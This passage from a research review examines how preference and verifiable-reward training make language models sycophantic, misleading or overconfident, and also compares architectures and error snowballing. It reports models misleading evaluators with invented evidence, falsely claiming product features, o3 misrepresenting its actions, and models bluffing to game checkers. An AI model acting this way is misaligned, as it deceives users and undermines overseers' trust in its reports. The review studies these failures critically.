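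The theory assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, so Shapira and colleagues also tested real reward models. They took questions from TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and similar tests, and added a user who suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

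They then had a model trained only with SFT write N answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward favoured it and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A matching model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic overall than the SFT model, even though the reward didn't favour agreement on most prompts. The number of prompts with a biased reward is therefore a poor guide to the overall effect, which also depends on the size of each gap and how unsure the starting model is.

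The theory also implies a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false view. In the two-answer example, λ = 1 cancels the gap and leaves agreement at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of the right size for each prompt prevents the increase in agreement while changing the RLHF result as little as possible. They didn't train a model with this penalty, and doing so would require a reliable automatic way to detect when a user is wrong and an answer agrees.

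### When optimisation reduces falsehoods

Preference training can also make models more truthful. Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3. This made the answers less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's misattribution of a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to slant its feedback towards what they liked.

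A better reward model would have removed more falsehoods. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic about misconceptions, then selected the highest-scoring of 4,096 answers to each. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers chosen by Claude 2's reward model were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal scorer that always preferred the truth. The reward model did better when the researchers put a request for truthful answers before the conversation it scored. Its weights were the same in both cases, so part of the problem was what it had learned to reward.

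This mixture makes sense if reward models give higher scores to both truth and agreement. It also fits the finding of Lin, Chua and Evans that chat models score well above similar base models on TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA questions contain no stated view for the model to agree with, so a reward model can score true answers higher there and still score agreement higher elsewhere.

### Persuasion without accuracy

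If raters can't check an answer, optimisation may favour whatever convinces them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using questions about long passages and programming problems. For the passage questions, they trained Llama 2 7B to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. They used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena.

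For programming, there weren't enough human ratings to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the answers about passages, with three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their output more often.

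| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong output that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models argued more consistently for wrong answers and supported them with more convincing invented evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests. The evaluators worked at least as hard on these outputs as on those from before RLHF. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong output misled people far less often, so the flawed reward was an important cause of the misleading output.

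Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for this experiment. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, but the training program cut them off after roughly the first 480. In 86% to 88% of cases, the truncated text didn't contain enough information to choose the right answer. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could only score how plausible an argument sounded.

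Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the full passages and the newer Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept their other changes but cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return, so something besides the missing text also mattered, perhaps the newer model or the instruction to reason before answering, which they didn't test separately. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, and they corrected only one of the three set-ups. Wen told them that the limited information was intentional, because human judges in an earlier study couldn't see the whole story either.

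The corrected run is good evidence that RLHF improves accuracy when the model and the reward model both have access to the facts. The original result supports only the claim that RLHF can teach a model to be persuasive when neither has that access, which is narrower than the paper's title. That still matters because real raters often judge claims they have no time to check. The programming result is less affected, although the program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code.

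### Claims that ignore what the model knows

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave a model the relevant facts and measured whether it still reported them after RLHF. They took the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech made without regard for the truth.

In their simulated shop, a user asks an assistant for a product with a certain feature. The user sees only prices, but the assistant also sees a table of features. The researchers varied the table's entry for the cheapest of three products, marking the feature as present, absent or unspecified. They compared Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction, and used a second language model to classify the assistant's claims.

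| What the table showed | Assistant claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Ignorance can't explain the last row, because the right answer was in the prompt. Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the same features and took the probability of its answer as its belief p. Their Bullshit Index compares this belief with the claim y, which is 1 if the assistant calls the statement true and 0 if it calls it false:

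BI = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

An index near 1 means the model's claims hardly depend on its beliefs. An index near 0 means the claims either follow its beliefs closely or consistently contradict them, as a systematic liar's would. After RLHF, the model's claims departed from its measured beliefs much more often than those beliefs became wrong. So RLHF mainly made the model less honest, whereas fine-tuning on new facts, described earlier, made models lose knowledge.

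The effect is very large, but the experiment was set up in a way that made it likely. Good news about a cheap product pleases a customer who hasn't yet received it, and the reward came before the customer could find out the truth. The experiment shows how this kind of reward can affect a small model, but it doesn't estimate how often current assistants lie.

### Language models as raters

Developers also use language models to judge answers in training, which replaces the raters' biases with those of the judge and its instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with 20 desirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for each value without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They also wrote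 instructions that favoured the opposite of each value.

They trained Llama 3.2 3B separately with each set of instructions. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to express a value agreed wrongly with users 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained to express its opposite and 37.9% for one trained with a neutral judge. The gap between the first two groups was in the same direction for all 20 values and had grown steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10.

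A three-point difference is small, especially since Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values likely to produce a difference. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. But only the judge's instructions differed between the paired runs, so the result is cleaner evidence that a reward can cause sycophancy than any comparison of finished assistants.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

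In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their ideas far too readily. The company withdrew the update within days and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Shapira and colleagues cite this explanation as consistent with their theory.

In a longer account, OpenAI said it had combined a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it, and the company's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy.

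The rollback restored the earlier model, which reversed every change at once. This is good evidence that something in the update caused the behaviour, but it does not show which part. The new reward might have been enough alone, or it might have done harm only in combination with the other changes. To find out, OpenAI would have had to train versions that each left out one change.

User ratings are a plausible cause, because users rate answers to their own prompts and may believe the mistakes in those prompts. Memory could also have contributed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before each question and found that wrongful agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. The models' weights didn't change, so a memory feature can make a model more sycophantic without new training.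 But the profiles were synthetic, and the result can't show how much memory contributed in April 2025.

### Agreement before preference training

Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and concluded that pretraining and SFT probably contribute too. Their measurement can't separate the effects of the two stages, because the model had been through both. Pretraining could well produce some agreement, since people often talk with others who share their views, and a model that predicts such conversations would learn to follow a stated opinion with support for it. SFT can add more, as the experiments on warmth showed.

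In the theory of Shapira and colleagues, RLHF can strengthen sycophancy but not create it, because it only changes the probability of answers that the starting model already gives. A model that never agreed with a false view before RLHF would still never do so afterwards. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 1, a model that agreed 1% of the time would then agree 2.7% of the time.

The distinction matters less under strong optimisation. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 7, agreement would rise from 0.1% to 52%, and anyone who tested the model before and after RLHF would reasonably say that RLHF had made it sycophantic. To find out how much each stage contributes, researchers need to test the model on the same conversations after every stage, and to compare RLHF runs whose rewards favour agreement with runs whose rewards don't.

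## Rewards from automatic checkers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the final answer, so a model gains nothing by flattering a rater. Developers use this method to train reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. In 2025, however, OpenAI found that two of its new reasoning models made more false claims about people than their predecessors did.

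### False claims by o3 and o4-mini

In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) compared them with the older reasoning model o1 on PersonQA, which tests models on publicly available facts about people. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Wrong among correct and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
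| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

The card doesn't describe the responses that were neither correct nor wrong, but most were probably abstentions. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less. It observed that o3 made more claims overall, both true and false, but didn't explain why. Per 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. So o3 does better if only right answers count, but if each wrong answer subtracts a point, o3 scores 26 and o1 scores 31. The higher error rate among o3's answers doesn't necessarily mean that it knew less, since the questions o1 skipped were probably harder.

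OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI removed the images from a test that asks questions about them. In 87% of cases, o3 responded deceptively, which the card defines as misrepresenting its reasoning or actions. OpenAI ran similar tests with broken web tools and with coding tasks that the model couldn't complete.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image, deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
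| Broken browsing tools, deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
| Impossible coding tasks, deceptive responses | 47% | 17% |
| AbstentionBench, unanswerable questions recognised | 44% | 53% |

A checker can encourage this behaviour if it rewards a lucky guess but not an admission that the image is missing, or if it ignores false statements before the final answer, such as a claim to have run tests. OpenAI similarly says that models can learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward. But it hasn't published how it rewarded o3, so outsiders can't confirm this.

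OpenAI changed the training for gpt-5-thinking by giving it tasks with disabled tools, missing inputs or insurmountable obstacles, and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The improvement was largest on tests that closely resemble this training and much smaller on AbstentionBench, which covers many kinds of unanswerable question. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers fell only from 46% to 40%. gpt-5-thinking differs from the earlier model in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that the new rewards helped and that their effect carried over only partly to other situations.

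Later models have mostly continued to improve. Aigazine, citing OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2, puts the share of incorrect claims in realistic conversations at 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, also citing an OpenAI card, reports that Astra is much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to claim it has finished work it hasn't done. Reasoning models therefore don't have to be as unreliable as o3 was, although the cards don't show how much of the progress came from rewards.

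### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Published comparisons of open models seem to contradict each other. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared six reasoning models with similar models that don't reason at length. The reasoning models hallucinated more on all three benchmarks, which Li and Ng attributed to reinforcement learning (RL). In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 12 pairs and found that whether reasoning models hallucinate more depends on how they were trained. In the table, the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples are long chains of thought, and the changes are in percentage points of accuracy.

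| Training of the reasoning model | Pairs | Change on SimpleQA | Change on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RL | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| RL only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| SFT only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Four of Li and Ng's six reasoning models were distilled rather than trained with RL themselves. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning smaller models on text written by its reasoning model R1. Yao and colleagues also found that distilled models usually did worse, so the two papers largely agree on these models, and the result provides little evidence about RL.

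The two papers do conflict over R1 itself, which both compared with DeepSeek-V3, but they used different tests. Li and Ng found that R1 hallucinated more. They used TruthfulQA and a similar Chinese test, HalluQA, which cover common misconceptions, and HaluEval, where the model picks the true answer from two candidates. Yao and colleagues found R1 more accurate, by 4.7 points on SimpleQA and 2.2 on TriviaQA, which mostly test whether a model can recall a fact.

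The papers also scored answers differently: Li and Ng counted false answers, while Yao and colleagues counted right ones and didn't separate errors from abstentions. A model that answers more questions can therefore do better on the second measure and worse on the first. For example, o3 gave more right answers and more wrong ones than o1. The difference in scoring can't explain the result on HaluEval, where models have to choose an answer, so R1 may really be worse at some judgements and better at recall.

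Neither set of comparisons isolates the training method. Yao and colleagues compared Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off, which tests the effect of reasoning before answering, not of RL. The models trained with RL alone came from other developers and started from different base models. One of them, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, fell from 45% to 16% on TriviaQA. Yao and colleagues suggest that such models get stuck repeating a flawed line of thought or give a final answer that doesn't match their reasoning. If so, the models may still contain the facts.

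Li and Ng also analysed mathematically how a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else could cause hallucinations. If a model is right with probability p, the updates from single attempts vary by about √((1 − p)/p) times their average size, or about ten times when p is 1%, so training on hard questions is unstable. A model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so it gets no signal to change. This explains why RL may fail to remove a confident error, but not why RL would create one.

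Their remedy, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimisation, also rewards the reasoning. A second model compares each sentence z of the reasoning with reference text and gives it a score F(z) of 1 if the text supports it, −1 if the text contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The total reward for N sentences is

R = R_answer + (1/N) · Σ F(zⱼ)

Li and Ng report fewer hallucinations and better performance in mathematics with this reward. The reward requires a reliable reference text for every question, so it is harder to apply than checking the final answer.

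Reviews have sometimes simplified this evidence. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites both papers as consistently finding more hallucination in reasoning models, which omits the gains that Yao and colleagues found for models trained with SFT and then RL. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a study in which one specified change improved reasoning and reduced factual reliability while everything else stayed the same, and found none among 58 sources. Hardly any of these studies could have detected such a trade-off, so it may still exist. Yu and colleagues recommend training from one starting model with randomly assigned rewards, keeping the data, computation and evaluation fixed, and repeating each run with several random seeds.

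### Lost refusals

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used RL to train four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. After training, all four models refused fewer unanswerable questions than before. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The models rarely refused even before training, so RL mostly removed a tendency that was already weak.

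The researchers then had OpenAI's o3-mini turn ordinary problems into unanswerable ones. In one problem, someone had erased a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting with 1. o3-mini removed the starting point, so the problem no longer had a single answer, but a model trained with ordinary RL assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. In a second set of runs, the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. The reward was 1 for correctly answering an answerable problem or refusing an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The table compares ordinary RL with this version.

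| Model | Refusals, unanswerable word problems | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, MATH-500 | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |

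So RL can teach refusal as well as suppress it. Teaching it lowers accuracy slightly on MATH-500 and more on AMC 2023, a harder test with only 40 problems. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, even outside mathematics. Their evidence is weaker than the refusal rates suggest. All the factual questions were unanswerable, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%, and the researchers didn't test how many ordinary factual questions the models now refused. The training also rewards refusal only on problems that nobody can solve. If a problem is answerable but too hard for the model, a guess still gets at least as much reward as "I don't know".

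### When bluffing pays

Some claims earn a reward because no checker can refute them. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied this with a task where a model decides whether a short Python program is correct or buggy. If the model answers "buggy", it must supply a counterexample (an input on which the program fails), which a checker can confirm. Tests can't confirm "correct", because a program that passes them may still fail on some other input.

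Half of the programs were correct, and the rest were copies with one change that introduced a bug. For example, one function for the nth term of an arithmetic progression used n − 2 instead of n − 1. For a first term of 1, a step of 2 and n = 5, the correct program returns 9 and the altered one returns 7, so these inputs are a valid counterexample. Answering "correct" earned a reward of b whether or not the program was correct, while a valid counterexample earned r and an invalid one earned 0. The researchers deliberately didn't check "correct" answers with hidden tests, so that every buggy program would represent one whose bug the tests miss. They call answering "correct" for a buggy program a bluff.

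Let p be the share of the model's counterexamples to buggy programs that the checker accepts. On a buggy program, bluffing always earns b, while trying to find the bug earns pr on average. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. If k of n answers are bluffs, the expected advantages over that average are

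bluff: ((n − k)/n) · (b − pr)

attempt: (k/n) · (pr − b)

Training therefore favours attempts when pr/b is greater than 1 and bluffs when it is less than 1, whatever the mix of answers. Suppose p = 0.7 and b = 1:

- If r/b = 1.2, an attempt earns 0.84 on average, so bluffing pays better. In a group of eight with four bluffs, each bluff has an expected advantage of +0.08 and each attempt −0.08.
- If r/b = 1.5, an attempt earns 1.05 on average, so trying pays slightly better. The advantages are now −0.025 for a bluff and +0.025 for an attempt.

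The break-even point is r/b = 1/0.7, or about 1.43. So a developer can make the reward for a proven bug 20% higher than the reward for an unchecked "correct" and still train the model to bluff.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven set-ups: two code models, four versions of a logic task and a test of abstention. They measured p before training, and counted a run as collapsed if the model ended up giving the honest verdict in at most 20% of the cases where it could have bluffed. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed, and most runs well below 1 did. The exact threshold is less certain, especially for code, where each model collapsed at 0.95 and stayed honest at 2, with only one run at each ratio.

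### Paying at random

In the logic task, the model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. It again receives a reward of b for one verdict, which needs no proof, and r for the other if it gives a valid proof. As a control, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that gave r for the honest verdict with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate, even if the proof was wrong. The checker and the lottery gave the same average reward at first, but under the lottery, writing better proofs did not raise the reward.

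When runs started at pr/b = 0.95, all four with the checker became less honest and then recovered, ending between 68% and 85% honest. Honesty collapsed in all four lottery runs. With the checker, the success rate rose from 77% to about 87%, which raised pr/b above 1 before bluffs had replaced the attempts. In the earlier example with r/b = 1.2, the success rate would have to pass 83% before that happened. Across nine matched pairs of runs that started below the threshold, five runs with the checker stayed honest and none with the lottery did.

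This is strong causal evidence because little else differs within a pair. Both runs start from the same model, train on the same problems with the same algorithm, and offer the same average reward at the start. A difference in pretraining data or model size can't explain the different outcomes, as it could for o3 and o1. Random variation between runs could explain them, so the repeated seeds matter. Two runs with the same reward at pr/b = 0.93, near the threshold, ended differently. Bottman and Oblomkov also fitted a simple model of the training and applied it to a harder version of the task. Before those runs had finished, they predicted that each run with the checker had at most a 13% chance of staying honest and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three runs with the checker passed the 60% mark for staying honest, and all the lottery runs collapsed.

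The results also suggest rewarding proofs generously at first and reducing the reward once the model has improved. On the harder logic task, three runs that followed this schedule ended 78% to 82% honest, compared with 20% to 47% for three runs that used the lower reward from the start.

### The early dip and the ceiling

The simple rule ignores the correct programs, on which "correct" is the right answer. Training on them makes the model say "correct" more often, and this spreads to the buggy ones. To account for it, Bottman and Oblomkov derive a condition for a single training step to make the model more honest:

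p̃r/b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate weighted towards programs on which the model's verdict still varies, and κ is the pull from the correct programs. κ is large at first and shrinks as the model's verdicts on those programs settle. Honesty can therefore fall before it recovers when pr/b is only a little above 1. For the code models, κ was a little over 1, so a ratio of about 2.1 was needed to avoid this dip. At a ratio of 1.25, honesty fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended. Training one code model only on buggy programs removed the dip, but within 30 steps the model was calling every correct program buggy.

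A high reward for finding bugs has a similar side effect, because the increased tendency to answer "buggy" extends to correct programs. The theoretical ceiling for the code models is a ratio of about 2.2. At a ratio of 2, they still recognised 79% and 78% of correct programs after training, about as many as before. At 3, they recognised only 45% and 52%, although they labelled about nine in ten buggy programs correctly. The useful range is therefore narrow, and a developer who measured only how many bugs a model caught would not notice that it recognised fewer correct programs.

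All the models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps. The logic and code models had learned to state their verdict first, so they couldn't use a long chain of thought to reach it. A larger reasoning model might improve its success rate faster, or find other ways to exploit the reward. "Honesty" here means giving the right verdict. Finding out whether a collapsed model still represents the truth requires measurements inside the network, which the next sections cover.

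### Paying for abstention and calibration

The penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues propose fits the same rule. Adding the penalty λ to every payoff doesn't change which response is best, but it turns "I don't know" into a sure payment of b = λ and a right answer into a payment of r = 1 + λ. Answering therefore pays better on average when

p(1 + λ)/λ > 1, or λ < p/(1 − p)

The risk is now that the model abstains too often. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with a model that got 70% of school mathematics problems right when it answered, which puts the threshold at about 2.3. By their published ratios, the model kept answering with a penalty of about 3, but with a penalty of about 9 it almost always said it didn't know, losing nearly all its coverage (the share of questions it answers). Ideally, it would still have answered the problems it was sure of.

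Other researchers have also had models abstain too much. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) found that one penalty made the model abstain too much for a time, while a harsher one made it abstain on everything. Gao and colleagues (2026) found that a fixed reward with separate values for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions can make a model abstain too much early in training and continue to do so. Their method, KARL, therefore lets the model explore before it learns when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead adjust the reward for abstention as training proceeds.

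Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond binary rewards*, avoid paying for abstention at all. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and the reward for a right answer includes a Brier score, which penalises the squared error of the stated confidence. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward can be written as

R = c − (q − c)²

For an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, which gives a reward of p². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. If that probability is 70%, the average reward is 0.49 for stating 70% and 0.40 for claiming certainty. For a guess with a 10% chance of being right, it is 0.01 for stating 10% and −0.80 for claiming certainty.

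This reward gives the model no reason to stop answering, so training need not reduce coverage. Correct answers can still be lost later, when someone decides which answers to trust. A user who accepts only answers with a stated confidence of at least 75% would reject the 70% answer above, although it is more likely right than wrong.

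## Changing the architecture or the decoding with the data held fixed

Some researchers trace falsehoods to the design of language models more than to their training data. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) call this the structural account in *From Architecture to Output*. They argue that attention retrieves whatever the model associates with the context, whether or not it applies, and that the pretraining objective has no term for truth. A model that writes from left to right also can't take back a wrong word, so it builds on the mistake. On this account, bad data makes hallucination worse but doesn't create it.

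Each part is plausible, and *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the difficulty of revisiting earlier words as a limit of left-to-right generation. But explaining how a network works doesn't show that a different network would make fewer errors. Every output of these models, true or false, passes through attention, so anyone can blame attention for any error without being proved wrong. A proper test replaces one component, keeps the training data the same and measures which errors change.

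### Replacing attention

Sadi and colleagues compared Pythia, which uses attention, with Mamba, a family of state-space models. Attention gives the network direct access to all the earlier text, while a state-space model keeps only a running summary of fixed size. In simplified form, it updates the summary h with each new token x and computes an output y:

hₜ = A·hₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ

yₜ = C·hₜ

A controls how much of the old summary the network keeps, B controls what the new token adds, and C controls what the network reads out. In Mamba, B and C depend on the current token, so the network can filter what it stores.

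Both families were trained on the Pile and use the same tokenizer, which gives five matched pairs of base models with up to about 2.8 billion parameters. The two largest models each answered 3 of 200 SimpleQA questions correctly. This is weak evidence that attention makes no difference to recall, because a real difference would be hard to detect with both scores so close to zero.

The main test used 111 easier facts, mostly about capitals, currencies and chemical symbols. The researchers put a false version of one fact, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney", at the start, middle or end of a text of 9 or 31 lines. The other lines were true and unrelated. This gave 666 items per model. The largest Pythia repeated the falsehood on 650 of them and the largest Mamba on 566.

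The table gives results for the 31-line texts, with Pythia first in each cell. The last column covers only facts that the model didn't know and that the text stated correctly.

| Parameters (Pythia / Mamba) | Repeated the planted falsehood | Knew the fact without the text | Found the true line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 95% / 51% | 41 / 54 of 111 | 68 of 70 / 43 of 57 |
| 1B / 790M | 97% / 71% | 27 / 97 of 111 | 83 of 84 / 14 of 14 |
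| 1.4B / 1.4B | 96% / 29% | 83 / 105 of 111 | 28 of 28 / 4 of 6 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 95% / 76% | 95 / 103 of 111 | 16 of 16 / 7 of 8 |

Sadi and colleagues left the smallest pair out of their conclusions because both models often failed to find the planted line. The last column shows that the larger Mamba models could usually find it, although the numbers are small. Mamba had also learned more of the facts, which might have made it less likely to repeat the falsehoods. But the gap remained when the researchers kept only facts that both models in a pair had learned. For the largest pair, Pythia repeated the falsehood on 264 of 279 items and Mamba on 210.

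The third column also casts doubt on the claim that recall doesn't depend on attention. Mamba recalled more of these easy facts at every size, though both families were trained on the same text. Attention may not be the reason, since the two families also differ in their training settings and other parts of the network. Mamba's rate of repeating falsehoods varies between 29% and 76% with no clear relation to size, so those other differences may matter a lot. Chance differences between training runs could also matter, since there is only one trained network of each kind and size.

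A bigger problem is that the prompt told the models to answer using only the text, and then asked what the capital of Australia was according to the text. The right answer was therefore "Sydney". Pythia followed the instruction better, while Mamba's "Canberra" was true but didn't follow the instruction. Sadi and colleagues interpret Mamba's answers as a sign that it weighs the text against what it learned in training. They acknowledge that it may instead be worse at retrieving a line from the text when it has another answer stored. Mamba's results fit this second explanation fairly well. The largest Mamba repeated the falsehood on 94% of items when the text had 9 lines and 76% when it had 31, although the extra lines were unrelated to the question.

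The experiment shows that two architectures can respond very differently to the same false line in the prompt, which matters for assistants that answer from retrieved web pages. It doesn't show that attention makes a model state falsehoods that aren't in the prompt.

The difference doesn't always go in this direction either. Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2024), in *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?*, tested many open models on 20 tasks. When asked to finish a well-known proverb with an unusual ending, FalconMamba, a state-space model without attention, scored 59, while the attention model Falcon scored 39, so FalconMamba was better at following the prompt against its memory. But FalconMamba got only 0.7% of PopQA's questions about obscure subjects right, compared with 17.5% for Falcon. Huang and colleagues didn't match the training data, and they didn't find these differences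 between Pythia and Mamba. Across all tasks, neither kind of architecture hallucinated more.

### How one error leads to others

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied what happens after a model commits to a wrong answer. They put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Each question was about whether a number is prime, whether a senator from a given state attended a given college, or whether a series of flights connects two cities. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", before working out the answer. GPT-4 was wrong 83% of the time and ChatGPT 60%.

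The models then followed their wrong answers with false justifications. GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but in a new conversation it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. When checked separately like this, GPT-4 identified 87% of its own false claims as false, and ChatGPT identified 67% of its own. Zhang and colleagues use the term "snowballed hallucinations" for claims that a model can identify as false but still generates because they are consistent with what it has already written.

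The questions about prime numbers are the weakest part of this evidence. All the numbers were prime, so "No" was the wrong answer to the original question and the right answer to every follow-up about a factor. A model that tends to say "No" would therefore appear to snowball. That tendency can't explain the results on the other two kinds of question, where the wrong answer was "Yes" and the model had to say "No" to take back a claim.

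When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, GPT-4's error rate fell from 83% to 4% and ChatGPT's from 60% to 9%. Committing too early was therefore a large part of the problem. But the instruction also gave the models more computation before they answered, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the first word.

Sadi and colleagues used a method called prefix repair to correct the first error in an answer. They collected answers to SimpleQA questions from three newer assistants and kept 111 in which the model stated a wrong fact and then built on it. For example, one model named the wrong developer of Japan's first arc lamp, then added an employer and a city. The researchers cut the answer off at the wrong name, inserted the right one (Ichisuke Fujioka) and let the model continue.

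Replacing the first error with the correct fact cut the share of answers with later errors from 92.5% to 48.1%. In a control, inserting a different wrong name worked just as well, so the drop doesn't show that the first error caused the others. Among the 97 answers that the models continued in both versions, 45% contained later errors after the correct fact and 39% after the new wrong name, a difference well within chance.

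Part of the improvement may come from how Sadi and colleagues chose the answers. They kept only those in which the model had elaborated on its mistake, so almost any new continuation was likely to look better. They could have measured this effect by keeping the original wrong name and sampling new continuations.

The two papers studied different kinds of ignorance. Zhang and colleagues chose questions that a model can't answer in one step but whose supporting claims it can often check. When Sadi and colleagues asked their questions again in a new conversation, the models got only 2 of 111 right. Because these models lacked the knowledge that snowballing would override, the result doesn't refute snowballing, but it does show that a string of false claims isn't enough to establish it. Sadi and colleagues suggest repeating prefix repair on questions that each model can answer separately. If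 snowballing is the cause, the right fact should then help more than another wrong one.

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) gives a simpler explanation, in which wrong text makes further wrong text more likely by association. In its example, a mention of *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely. This could happen whether or not the model has learned the truth.

### Writing in a different order

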